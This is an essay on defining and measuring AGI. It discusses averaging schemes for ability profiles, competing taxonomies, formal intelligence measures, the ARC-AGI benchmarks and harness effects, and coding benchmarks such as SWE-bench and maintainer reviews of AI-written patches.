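At p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean. As p falls, low scores pull the result down further. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. At p = −1 the result is the harmonic mean, and for very large negative values of p it is close to the lowest score.

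Suppose a system scores 100 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is 90, but its geometric mean is 0 because the product of its scores is 0. A system that scored 90 in every domain would have a mean of 90 for any value of p.

| Ten domain scores | Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | p = ½ | Geometric mean (p = 0) | Harmonic mean (p = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
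| Nine at 100, one at 10 | 91 | 87 | 79 | 53 |
| Nine at 100, one at 0 | 90 | 81 | 0 | 0 |

Fourati averages M(p) over p from −1 to 1 instead of choosing a single value. By this measure GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%. (Fourati started from a slightly different total for GPT-5, 58%.) Fourati supports the 24% figure by noting that it is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, but this is weak support because percentages from tests of different difficulty aren't directly comparable.

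The strict means are also very sensitive to small changes near zero. In the table, raising the weakest domain from 0 to 10 adds 1 point to the arithmetic mean and 79 to the geometric mean. Fourati replaces every zero with a tiny positive number so that the formula works for all values of p, which makes GPT-5's geometric mean 16% instead of 0%. If that number were a thousand times smaller, the mean would be about 8%.

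The way psychologists divide up the domains matters even more. McGrew's list of sixteen abilities treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one, although later versions of the theory separate them. GPT-5 earned 4 of the 20 points available for the two together. Merging them would leave it with nine domains, none with a score of zero, and a geometric mean of about 54%. Fourati also considers a real improvement in memory, in which GPT-5's storage score rises from 0% to 30%. With the published scores, that would raise the geometric mean by about as much as merging the two domains.

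The choice of mean doesn't affect what counts as AGI under the definition, because a total of 100% requires full marks in every domain whichever mean is used. It matters for partial scores. Khoja and Hiscott describe GPT-5 as roughly halfway to AGI, which makes sense only if points in one domain are worth as much as points in another. It also matters for any threshold below 100%, because a system that scored 95% could still be missing half of one domain.

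### Should one ability make up for another?

Fourati argues that people's abilities depend on one another, so that a poor working memory limits reasoning, for instance, and a severe deficit in one faculty usually leaves a person impaired. But someone can be impaired and still be intelligent. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of new events. He needed care for the rest of his life, yet he scored above average on an intelligence test. Someone born deaf might score zero for auditory processing, and a geometric mean would then put that person's general intelligence at zero.

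Using one value of p for all ten domains makes every domain equally indispensable, but a system that cannot reason is a much worse candidate for AGI than one that cannot hear. It seems better to set a minimum for each ability that a system needs to cope with unfamiliar problems, and to let the other abilities compensate for one another. Someone would then have to defend each minimum separately, and the right minimum might depend on the purpose of the assessment. An employer who wants a system to run a project for six months has more reason to insist on memory than a philosopher who wants to know whether the system is intelligent.

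The weights can be disputed in the same way. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory for a different score, which gives half the weight to sensing and movement. A system with no body could score at most 50%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their equal weights are one reasonable choice among others.

### Google DeepMind's taxonomy

In March 2026, Ryan Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a different list of abilities in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They say earlier efforts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, don't cover the full breadth of human cognition. Eight of their ten abilities are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting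 impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of the eight.

Some of the differences are smaller than they look. Hendrycks and colleagues have no domain for social skills, but they test theory of mind under reasoning and recognition of facial expressions under vision. The two teams differ more clearly over speed. Hendrycks and colleagues make it one of their ten domains, while the DeepMind team measures it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. The DeepMind taxonomy includes programming only in small pieces, listing understanding code under perception and writing it under generation.

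The DeepMind team also proposes a way to compare systems with people. Testers would first give a system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. They would keep the tasks private, so that no system could train on them, and have an independent party check the results. A large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would then do the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, testers would calculate the percentage of these people the system outperforms in each faculty.

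The result is a profile of ten percentiles with no overall average, so a high score in one faculty cannot hide a low score in another. The DeepMind team thinks a system that lags behind people in even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. But they allow that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. A system that cannot hear could therefore do well in perception, depending on how testers combined the scores for sight, hearing and text.

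The paper describes one profile in which a system beats the median person in all ten faculties. It says this system matches at least half of the human sample, which is true of each faculty taken separately. But few people are above the median in all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. Human abilities do correlate, and if every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, the figure would be one in eleven. This profile is therefore a much higher standard than "as good as a typical adult".

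Nobody can yet apply the method in full, because several of the faculties lack good tests. When Google DeepMind announced *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, it offered $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five faculties with the largest evaluation gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

### Using human tests on machines

Tests designed for people may measure something else in a machine. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard test of reasoning, people look at a pattern of shapes and choose the missing piece. Khoja and Hiscott report that the leading models of 2025 did worse than most people when given the puzzles as images. When given descriptions in words, the models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. Nearly everyone who takes the test can see the shapes clearly, so differences between people's scores mostly reflect reasoning,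 but a machine's score may depend just as much on how well it sees.

The list of abilities comes from factor analysis, which works on differences between people, so it can't reveal an ability that everyone has to the same degree. If all healthy adults were equally good at keeping track of which room they were in, their scores wouldn't vary, and no factor would appear. Machines might fail at such things. Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid this problem by including tasks that nearly every adult can do, such as remembering what the previous day's conversation was about. GPT-5 lost many of its points on these simple tasks.

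The correlations may mean something different in machines. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, which found that many capabilities of AI systems rise with the computing used in training. Abilities that all rise with computing will correlate across systems, much as children's vocabulary and shoe size both increase with age. But this doesn't mean the abilities depend on one another within a system, and developers can add an ability separately. GPT-4 scored zero on vision and hearing, and part of GPT-5's improvement came from added support for images and sound.

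Hendrycks and colleagues' approach partly answers this, since they don't infer untested abilities from tested ones. They specify tasks for each narrow ability, and a system must pass them all to score 100%. They also advise testers to rephrase questions or write similar new ones, in case a system has trained on the originals. But their choice of abilities still comes from research on how people differ. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* considers that origin partly a strength, because the list of domains is set in advance and nobody can quietly drop one after a favoured system fails it. It also points out that the weights and the way the tests are adapted to machines are new choices that the psychological theory doesn't settle.

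The DeepMind team concedes more. They accept that some parts of human cognition may be irrelevant to machines, and that machines have abilities people lack, such as reading text without seeing or touching it. They also say researchers still need to show how a weakness in each faculty affects practical work.

### When a tool stands in for memory

A system can sometimes use a workaround to pass a test of an ability it lacks. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create a false impression of generality. For example, a model with no lasting memory can reread a long record of its earlier work, and a model that recalls facts unreliably can search for them. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rereading to fail in practice on tasks that take days or weeks, because it takes a lot of computation and the growing record overloads the model's attention. They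 suggest one possible form of real long-term memory, a component that keeps adjusting the model's internal settings as it gains experience.

The DeepMind team would instead test the whole system, including its built-in tools. Companies often don't disclose how the parts fit together, and a test of the bare model wouldn't show how the system performs in use. The team admits that a model's measured intelligence would then, oddly, depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Some tests would also stop measuring what they are meant to, because a system that can search the internet doesn't need to remember any history. The team says the people in the comparison should at least have the same tools.

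Changing the harness raised Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games from 62.7% to 99.9%. The standard harness, which gave the lower score, already lets a model carry forward notes it selects, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) attributes the higher score to an adapter that also preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Neither score is evidence of memory that lasts for months, and Forrester says that what Astra learned in the games is lost when the run ends.

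It is unclear whether a system would earn the ten points for memory storage if a harness kept the model's notes for months. Many of the questions, such as what is on the user's grocery list, are easy for a system that can search its own notes. Others require it to keep applying a user's preferences without a reminder, so it would have to look up those preferences at the right times. Skills are harder to write down than a grocery list, and a pianist who forgot every practice session could not regain the ability to play by reading a perfect diary of them.

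## AGI as efficient learning of new skills

Lists of tasks or abilities measure what a system can already do. Some researchers think the purpose of general intelligence is to handle unfamiliar situations, so they define intelligence by how well a system does in such situations, or by how much practice it needs before it does well.

### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, Legg's doctoral supervisor, proposed a formula in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They took intelligence to be "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment is whatever responds to those actions with new observations and rewards. In chess, the environment consists of the board, the rules and the opponent, and the agent might receive a reward of 1 for winning. The formula is

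Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Υ (upsilon) is the intelligence of the agent π. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each environment is weighted by 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with every extra bit. The weights keep the infinite sum finite and follow Occam's razor, since an agent that knows nothing about its surroundings should treat simpler environments as more likely.

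Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 4 and 8 bits, and two agents with these invented rewards:

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | All-rounder's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Medium | 4 | 1/16 | 0 | 1 |
| Complex | 8 | 1/256 | 0 | 1 |
| **Υ** | | | **0.250** | **0.191** |

The specialist scores as more intelligent, although it fails completely in two of the three environments. With infinitely many environments, a specialist would lose more points, but the simple environments would still have most of the weight. Simulating an open-source project with human maintainers would take an enormously long program. Even if that program were only 1,000 bits long, the project's weight would have about 300 zeros after the decimal point, so getting changes merged would add practically nothing to an agent's score.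 Under this measure, a system's record of open-source contributions and new theorems matters only as a hint about how it would do in simpler environments.

Nobody can calculate Υ, because that would require finding the shortest program that simulates each environment. One would have to run every shorter program to check what it does, but some programs never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method exists for identifying them.

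Complexity also depends on the reference machine, the computer or programming language used for the programs. A game that takes two instructions in one language may take eight in another. If a different language swapped the complexities of the simple and complex environments in the table, the specialist would score 0.004 and the all-rounder 0.314. Complexities measured in any two languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them. This difference is small relative to the length of very long programs, but short programs receive most of the weight in the score. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that for any agent a computer can run, some reference machine brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. The formula can therefore rank agents only after someone has chosen a reference machine, and it provides no basis for that choice.

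### Skill and what it cost

Υ depends only on how an agent behaves, so an agent scores the same whether it worked out what to do or its designers built the answers in. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, thought intelligence lay in this difference. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills across some range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far it has to generalise. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* puts this more simply: "how quickly can you learn new skills?"

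Chollet also gave a formula. For one task and one course of practice, leaving out the weights, it comes to

θ × GD / (P + E)

θ is the level of skill the system reaches. P is the task-relevant knowledge the system had at the start, and E is the relevant information it picked up in practice. GD, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of what the test requires that practice did not supply. Chollet averages this quantity over possible courses of practice and then over all the tasks in the chosen range.

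Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a new card game. The measure multiplies skill (θ) by generalisation difficulty (GD), then divides by the sum of prior knowledge (P) and practice (E). Both systems have θ = 1 and GD = 0.5. The first started with little relevant knowledge (P = 0.1) and needed little practice (E = 0.15), so it scores 2. The second started with much more knowledge (P = 0.4) and needed much more practice (E = 0.6), so it scores 0.5. They play equally well, but by this measure the first is four times as intelligent. If the test contained nothing beyond what the systems had practised, GD would be 0 and both would score 0 however well they played.

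This is why Chollet regards skill at any fixed task as weak evidence of intelligence. Once developers know the task, they can produce the skill by writing in expert knowledge, which raises P, or by training on more examples, which raises E. A champion chess program built either way may be unable to learn draughts. Merged pull requests and checked proofs likewise show how skilled the two-ability system is, but not how much prior knowledge and training it needed to reach that skill.

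*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives a more specific reason to doubt that code and proofs are evidence of AGI. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, holds that current reasoning models can automate any field if the underlying model knows enough about it and something can check the answers exactly, so that the model can practise against the checker. Automated tests do this for software, and proof assistants do it for mathematics. If the foundation is right, a system could become very good at both without being good at learning in general.

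### Puzzles that nobody has practised

Chollet's formula relies on shortest programs just as Legg and Hutter's does, so nobody can calculate it either. Chollet therefore published a test with the 2019 paper, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has its own hidden rule. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured input and output grids and has to produce the output for a new input. In an invented example, each input contains several blobs on a black background, and each output contains only the largest blob, moved to the top left corner.

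The design tries to limit prior knowledge (P) and experience (E) for everyone. The puzzles use no words or facts about the world, only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as basic geometry and the idea that objects persist. Each puzzle comes with only a few examples, which leaves little room for practice. And since each puzzle is unique, remembering the answers to others should not help.

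This worked for years. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the best scores stayed near 34% until early 2024, while language models grew more than 10,000-fold. Then researchers let models use more computing on each puzzle during the test. One technique, test-time training, adjusts a model's internal settings using the puzzle's examples. It reached 53.5% in the 2024 competition. That December, OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. In a statement that Willison (2024) reproduced, Chollet credited o3 with "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models". OpenAI had trained o3 on the public puzzles, though not on the ones in the test.

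ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but combined several rules in each puzzle. Its designers tested the puzzles on more than 400 people with no training to make sure people could solve each one. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with games.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Typical time for a person | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | A few minutes, at most about 20 |
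| Winner of the first competition | 20% | 24% | 73% |
| GPT-6.2, November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The last row comes from ARC Prize's *Results*. The competition figure for ARC-AGI-3 comes from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The system that scored it had to run offline, unlike OpenAI's.

### Games without instructions

An ARC-AGI-3 game shows the player a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. There are no instructions on the screen, so the player has to find out what the keys do and how to win by trying things. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

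The designers checked that the games were new using a method similar to Legg and Hutter's measure of complexity. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. The designers also tested each level with random play and rejected any level that random moves solved more than once in 10,000 attempts.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the benchmark includes only games that at least two of them finished. The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that every game is solvable by some people, not that a typical person can solve them all.

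To set the human baseline for a level, the designers ranked the people who completed it by how many actions they took and chose one near the middle, such as the third of five. A system's score on a level is

(h / a)²

where h is the baseline number of actions and a is the number the system took. There is a cap, so that one lucky shortcut cannot dominate the result. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game of five levels the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15, so a system that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%.

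Counting actions is a way to measure E, since every action gives the player more experience with the game. The count leaves out whatever the system learned before the game began. It also leaves out thinking, so a model may reason for an hour between two moves without lowering its score.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best of the leading models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

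### What Astra's two scores measure

In September 2026, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. The model and its knowledge were the same in both cases, so the gap must come from how much of its reasoning each harness preserved.

OpenAI had already found the problem when testing an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness at the time deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. The model could see most of what it had done but not why, so it had to work the game out again at each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced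 a sixth as much output.

ARC Prize's detailed results for Astra fit this explanation. With the standard harness, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed. With the other harness, it was at least 96.7% at every setting. Astra seems to have been able to work out the games as long as it didn't have to keep starting again.

The lower figure measures how well a model does under standard conditions, which are the same for every company's model and require it to decide what to write down for itself. The higher figure measures how well it does with the memory features its maker designed for it. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, but it now publishes both results. Chollet told The Decoder that different settings for different companies were acceptable "as long as the settings and the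 cost are clearly reported".

In March the foundation had refused to count any special harness, because a human designer can put the answers into it. One harness that researchers built around three of the public games took Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. But the harness that raised Astra's score has the same settings that OpenAI uses in its ordinary products, and those settings helped across a private set of games that nobody had tuned them for. So 99.9% is the better guide to whether Astra learns new games efficiently.

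Both percentages reflect efficiency as well as completion, so they are not the share of games that Astra finished. A system could score 62.7% by completing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or by playing some games perfectly and getting stuck in others. The average person scores below 100%. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but the estimate is plausible because people lose points when they fail to finish, and the squaring in the scoring rule increases the penalty for extra actions.

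In another run, with its reasoning preserved and effort set to maximum, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline excludes people who gave up on a level, so Astra was beating the typical successful player. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected machines to keep needing far more exploration than people even after they could win. Astra also invented a shorthand for its notes, listing objects, positions, rules and planned moves, which looks much more like working out a game than trying every key.

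Astra was far less cost-efficient than the human testers. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games, while the testers received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed.

ARC Prize had said in advance that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated the warning when Astra came close to one. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games test only a small part of those skills, since they have fixed rules, no randomness and a definite end. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the result impressive but expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". Still, a system that could only write code and prove theorems would have had no obvious way to win these games, so Astra's result is evidence of generality that a record of proofs cannot provide.

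### Whether training should count against a system

Each game was new to Astra, but it had already been trained on a large part of the internet. The denominator of Chollet's formula includes both prior knowledge and experience, so this training counts either way. It is prior knowledge if the learner is the finished model, and experience if the learner is the whole process that turned an untrained network into Astra. Only the part of the training relevant to the games should count.

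Mithil Vakde works on the version of the problem in which a system starts with almost no prior knowledge. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small model he trained from scratch in an hour and a half on a single graphics card, using only about a thousand puzzles. The model scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 test and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde considers the benchmark far from saturated, apart from results by large language models and systems trained on large numbers of artificial puzzles.

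People don't start from nothing either. Evolution gave them eyes and brains suited to tracking objects, and the adults who tested ARC-AGI-3 had spent decades using them, in many cases on video games. Restricting the test to core knowledge, which people and AI systems can both be expected to have, is supposed to cancel out this advantage. But it can't cancel out the advantage of a system that has practised on millions of similar puzzles.

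The foundation thinks this happened with the first two versions. A developer can repeatedly ask a model to invent puzzles in the same style, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the successful reasoning. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning referred to green as colour 3 and magenta as colour 6. ARC puzzles use those codes, but nobody had mentioned ARC or the codes to the model. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) concludes that the reasoning of leading models is still limited by what their training covered. Developers could also generate imitation ARC-AGI-3 games, and outsiders cannot inspect Astra's training to find out whether OpenAI did.

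Much of the dispute goes away once the learner is specified as either the trained system or the process that produced it. Once trained, Astra learns unfamiliar games of this kind with less practice than people need, but its training took vastly more data than any child gets. Similarly, someone who already speaks four languages may pick up a fifth in months. An employer who needs the fifth language can ignore the other four, but a psychologist comparing talent for languages has to take them into account. If AGI means a system that can take on new work, Astra's learning speed after training matters more, as long as the new work isn't too far from that training. If the training covered only a limited range of tasks, its need for so much data predicts where the system will fail.

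### Learning that lasts

ARC-AGI-3 scores a system on learning a game but not on remembering it a week later. Chollet's formula has no term for forgetting either, so a system that learned quickly and then forgot everything could score very well.

The top competition entries show that the games require little lasting change to the model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. During a game, the system records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code in files, which it consults when its working context fills up. The model's weights don't change in response to the games it is playing.

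Arguably, this is enough, because the next session can begin from the files if they survive, and people also rely on notes. But notes would not have helped the forgetful pianist, and people can keep a skill without remembering the practice. The psychologist Brenda Milner found that Henry Molaison, who had amnesia, got better over three days at tracing a star while watching his hand in a mirror, although each day he did not remember doing it before.

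The definition may not need lasting memory as a separate requirement, since forgetting already makes learning inefficient over a longer period. Suppose a person and a machine each need 200 actions to learn a procedure, and their job requires it on 50 separate days. The person learns it once, in 200 actions. A machine that starts afresh each day needs 10,000 actions, and even if good notes cut the relearning to 20 actions a day after the first day, it needs 1,180. A test that measured efficiency over months would penalise forgetting without anyone having to decide whether memory is part of intelligence. ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency over a single game, so Astra's score is little evidence of how it would do in a job.

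### Repairing the test or moving the standard

ARC-AGI-3 went from almost unsolved to saturated in about six months. ARC Prize (2025) treats AGI as the point at which nobody can find any more tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, so each new version of the benchmark is another search for such tasks, much like the second stage of Legg's test for minimal AGI. Such a search can rule out AGI but never quite confirm it, and the result depends on where the searchers look. A sceptic might also say that whenever machines pass one version, the foundation produces a harder one and declares that AGI is still some way off. The foundation partly agrees, since *ARC-AGI-3* calls the gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target", but it doesn't accept that the standard moves.

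Version 3 was partly meant to make practising on the public set less helpful, so its designers made the private games deliberately unlike the public ones and published only 25 of 135. New grid puzzles of an unfamiliar kind could have achieved this, but the games also test exploration and the ability to work out a goal, which the earlier versions did not. People have these abilities and the definition always implied them, so adding them seems fair. However, a system that passed version 2 and failed version 3 had not become worse at what version 2 measured.

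According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release a successor, ARC-AGI-4, in the first quarter of 2027 and wants it to test invention, meaning the creation of new ideas rather than the use of known ones. The ARC Prize team apparently does not think that recent mathematics has settled whether AI can do this. It cites the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a sign that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them, using the same planning, memory and exploration that the games require.

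Versions 2 and 3 had a safeguard against setting the standard too high, because the designers tested every puzzle or game on members of the public and kept only those that some of them could solve. If untrained people can also pass ARC-AGI-4 in an afternoon at a testing centre, it will measure the same gap as before. If it requires originality that few people have, the foundation will be comparing AI with exceptional people instead of ordinary ones, and a system could fail the test even though it can learn everything that most people can.

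## Contributing to open-source software as a test

An open-source project has users, a history and people to persuade. The ARC-AGI games have none of these, so contributing to open source can test abilities that the games leave out. How many it tests depends on what counts as a contribution.

### Degrees of contribution

A patch is a small change to existing code. Other contributions ask for more judgement, a longer memory and more skill with people.

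| Contribution | Judgement | Memory | Dealing with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patch for a described bug | Find the cause and fix it without breaking anything else | The code and the bug report, for one session | Almost none |
| An accepted pull request | Meet the project's standards, including unwritten ones | The discussion of the change, over days or weeks | Answer objections and revise |
| A feature the system proposed itself | Decide what is worth adding | What users have asked for and what the project has already rejected | Persuade maintainers who did not ask for it |
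| A new project that others use | Choose a problem and design a solution from nothing | The reasons for early design decisions | Win users and answer their questions |
| Maintaining a project over years | Decide which changes to refuse and which old behaviour to keep | Years of decisions, and who relies on them | Settle disputes and keep security reports confidential |

In the example of the calendar program that mishandles leap years, the person who reported the bug noticed it, decided that it mattered and described it, so the contributor only has to find the cause and fix it. Someone who proposes a new feature, such as support for the Islamic calendar, has to find out whether users want it and whether the maintainers have rejected something similar before. If the maintainers accept the feature, they have to keep it working for everyone who relies on it, perhaps long after the contributor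 has left.

The rows don't have to be achieved in order, since a programmer can publish a popular new program without persuading another project's maintainers to accept a contribution.

A computer can check a patch in minutes, but testing whether a system can maintain a project over the long term takes years. Coding agents, which are language models in a harness that lets them edit and run code, began sending pull requests in large numbers only in 2025, so almost all the evidence is about patches and pull requests.

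### How SWE-bench works

The best-known test of patches is *SWE-bench* (2023), which turns old bug reports into exam questions. Its designers took 2,294 problems from 12 popular projects written in the programming language Python. All the projects are on GitHub, a website where many open-source projects keep their code and discuss changes. Each problem goes through the same steps:

1. The designers find a merged pull request that fixed a reported issue and came with tests.
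2. They restore the project's code to its state just before the fix.
3. They run the tests with and without the fix. Some tests fail without it and pass with it ("fail-to-pass"), and others pass both times ("pass-to-pass").
4. The model receives the old code and the text of the issue, but not the fix or the new tests, and writes a patch.
5. A program applies the patch and runs both groups of tests. The model has solved the problem only if every test passes.

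For the leap-year bug, a fail-to-pass test might check that the calendar now includes 29 February 2028, and a pass-to-pass test might check that 2027 still has 365 days.

In 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems. Some of the rest were unfair, with faults such as vague descriptions and overly specific tests, according to *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024). OpenAI worked with the designers on a cleaner set of 500 problems, SWE-bench Verified, but the research group Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of these were still flawed. By June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had scored 95.5% and Claude Fable 5 95.0%, according to R&D World (2026), which left almost no room to distinguish between models on the benchmark.

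### Leaks and broken questions

Another weakness of using old issues as a test is that their fixes are public, so a model may have read them in training. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that SWE-bench Verified had both this problem and basic design faults. OpenAI had therefore told developers to use a successor, SWE-bench Pro, whose problems need larger changes. These changes average 107 lines across about four files, according to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, and the best model at launch in 2025 solved 23.3% of the problems.

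Eight months later the top score on the 731 public problems was 80.3%. OpenAI then audited the benchmark. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious problems for two separate reviews. In one, AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of the problems broken. In the other, software engineers, five per problem, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public problems were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

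The audit makes later scores hard to interpret. LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Pro* lists a score of 93.0% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, taken from Anthropic's own report on the model. If Anthropic used all 731 problems, Fable 5.2 failed about 51. Leaving out problems that are too easy because their tests miss incomplete fixes, each review found at least 170 whose tests require unstated details or contradict the instructions. Even if all 51 failures were among these, Fable 5.2 passed about 120 of them. It could have passed many of them through lucky guesses and a good sense of each project's habits, or because it had seen the original fixes.

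Scale AI also keeps a set of problems from companies' private code, which models are less likely to have read. Morph, which sells tools for coding agents, reports that in September 2026 the best model on Scale AI's standardised tests solved 61.5% of the public problems and 51.5% of the private ones. The gap could come from leaked answers or from harder private code. Neither Fable 5.1 nor Astra had an entry.

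The designers of another benchmark, DeepSWE, avoid published answers by having people write new problems for real projects. One problem, described in *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, is to let programmers using a small language called ABS select every second or third item from a list. Solutions need about 5.5 times as much code as those for SWE-bench Pro, and the instructions are shorter. Astra scored 74.1% on version 1.1 in September 2026, according to InfoQ (2026). Two other recent coding benchmarks also leave room for improvement, as the November 2026 results in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* show:

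| Benchmark | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2 | 69.9% | 62.3% | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 49.1% | 45.5% | 42.8% | 41.1% |

New problems become old ones once people publish solutions, so DeepSWE will probably need replacing too.

### Would maintainers merge the patch?

A patch can pass every test and still be one that no maintainer wants, perhaps because it copies the same code into five places. To measure how often this happens, the research organisation METR (2026) paid four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches written by AI and 47 written by people. The maintainers did not know which were which. The projects had merged all 47 of the human patches years earlier.

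The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. On average, they rated these patches about 90% ready, so many of the rejections were probably over small matters on which maintainers differ. METR treated 68% as the practical maximum and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

After this adjustment, models scored about 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their patches than when automatic tests did. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some broke the project's conventions or were needlessly long, but others damaged unrelated code or failed to fix the bug.

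METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work, because each had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, whereas human contributors usually revise their changes. But the maintainers excused missing tests, which made the review easier for the AI. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so "half" describes an earlier generation of models.

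A benchmark from July 2026 suggests that passing tests and writing code people want were still different skills. Senior SWE-Bench, run by the data company Snorkel, gives one score for working solutions and another for solutions that also meet standards of design and taste. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reports these results:

| Model | Working solutions | Working and tasteful |
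|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-5.5 came first by one measure and last by the other. But the taste score comes from the benchmark's own judge and rubrics, so real maintainers might rank the models differently.

### What happens to agents' pull requests

Agents also send pull requests to working projects, where accepting or rejecting them has consequences. The largest collection, AIDev, contains 932,791 pull requests by coding agents in 116,211 projects, according to *VeeReview* (2026). Li and colleagues built it from GitHub pull requests they gathered in 2025, so studies published in 2026 that use it often describe outdated agents.

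*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) studied pull requests by AI agents to projects with at least 500 GitHub stars, a rough sign of popularity. Maintainers had merged 6,774 (61%) of the 11,048 pull requests with a final decision. Bug fixes did somewhat worse in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), where 46% of 3,225 fixes by four agents were rejected. That figure excludes OpenAI's Codex, which contributed a large share of the pull requests in the AIDev dataset.

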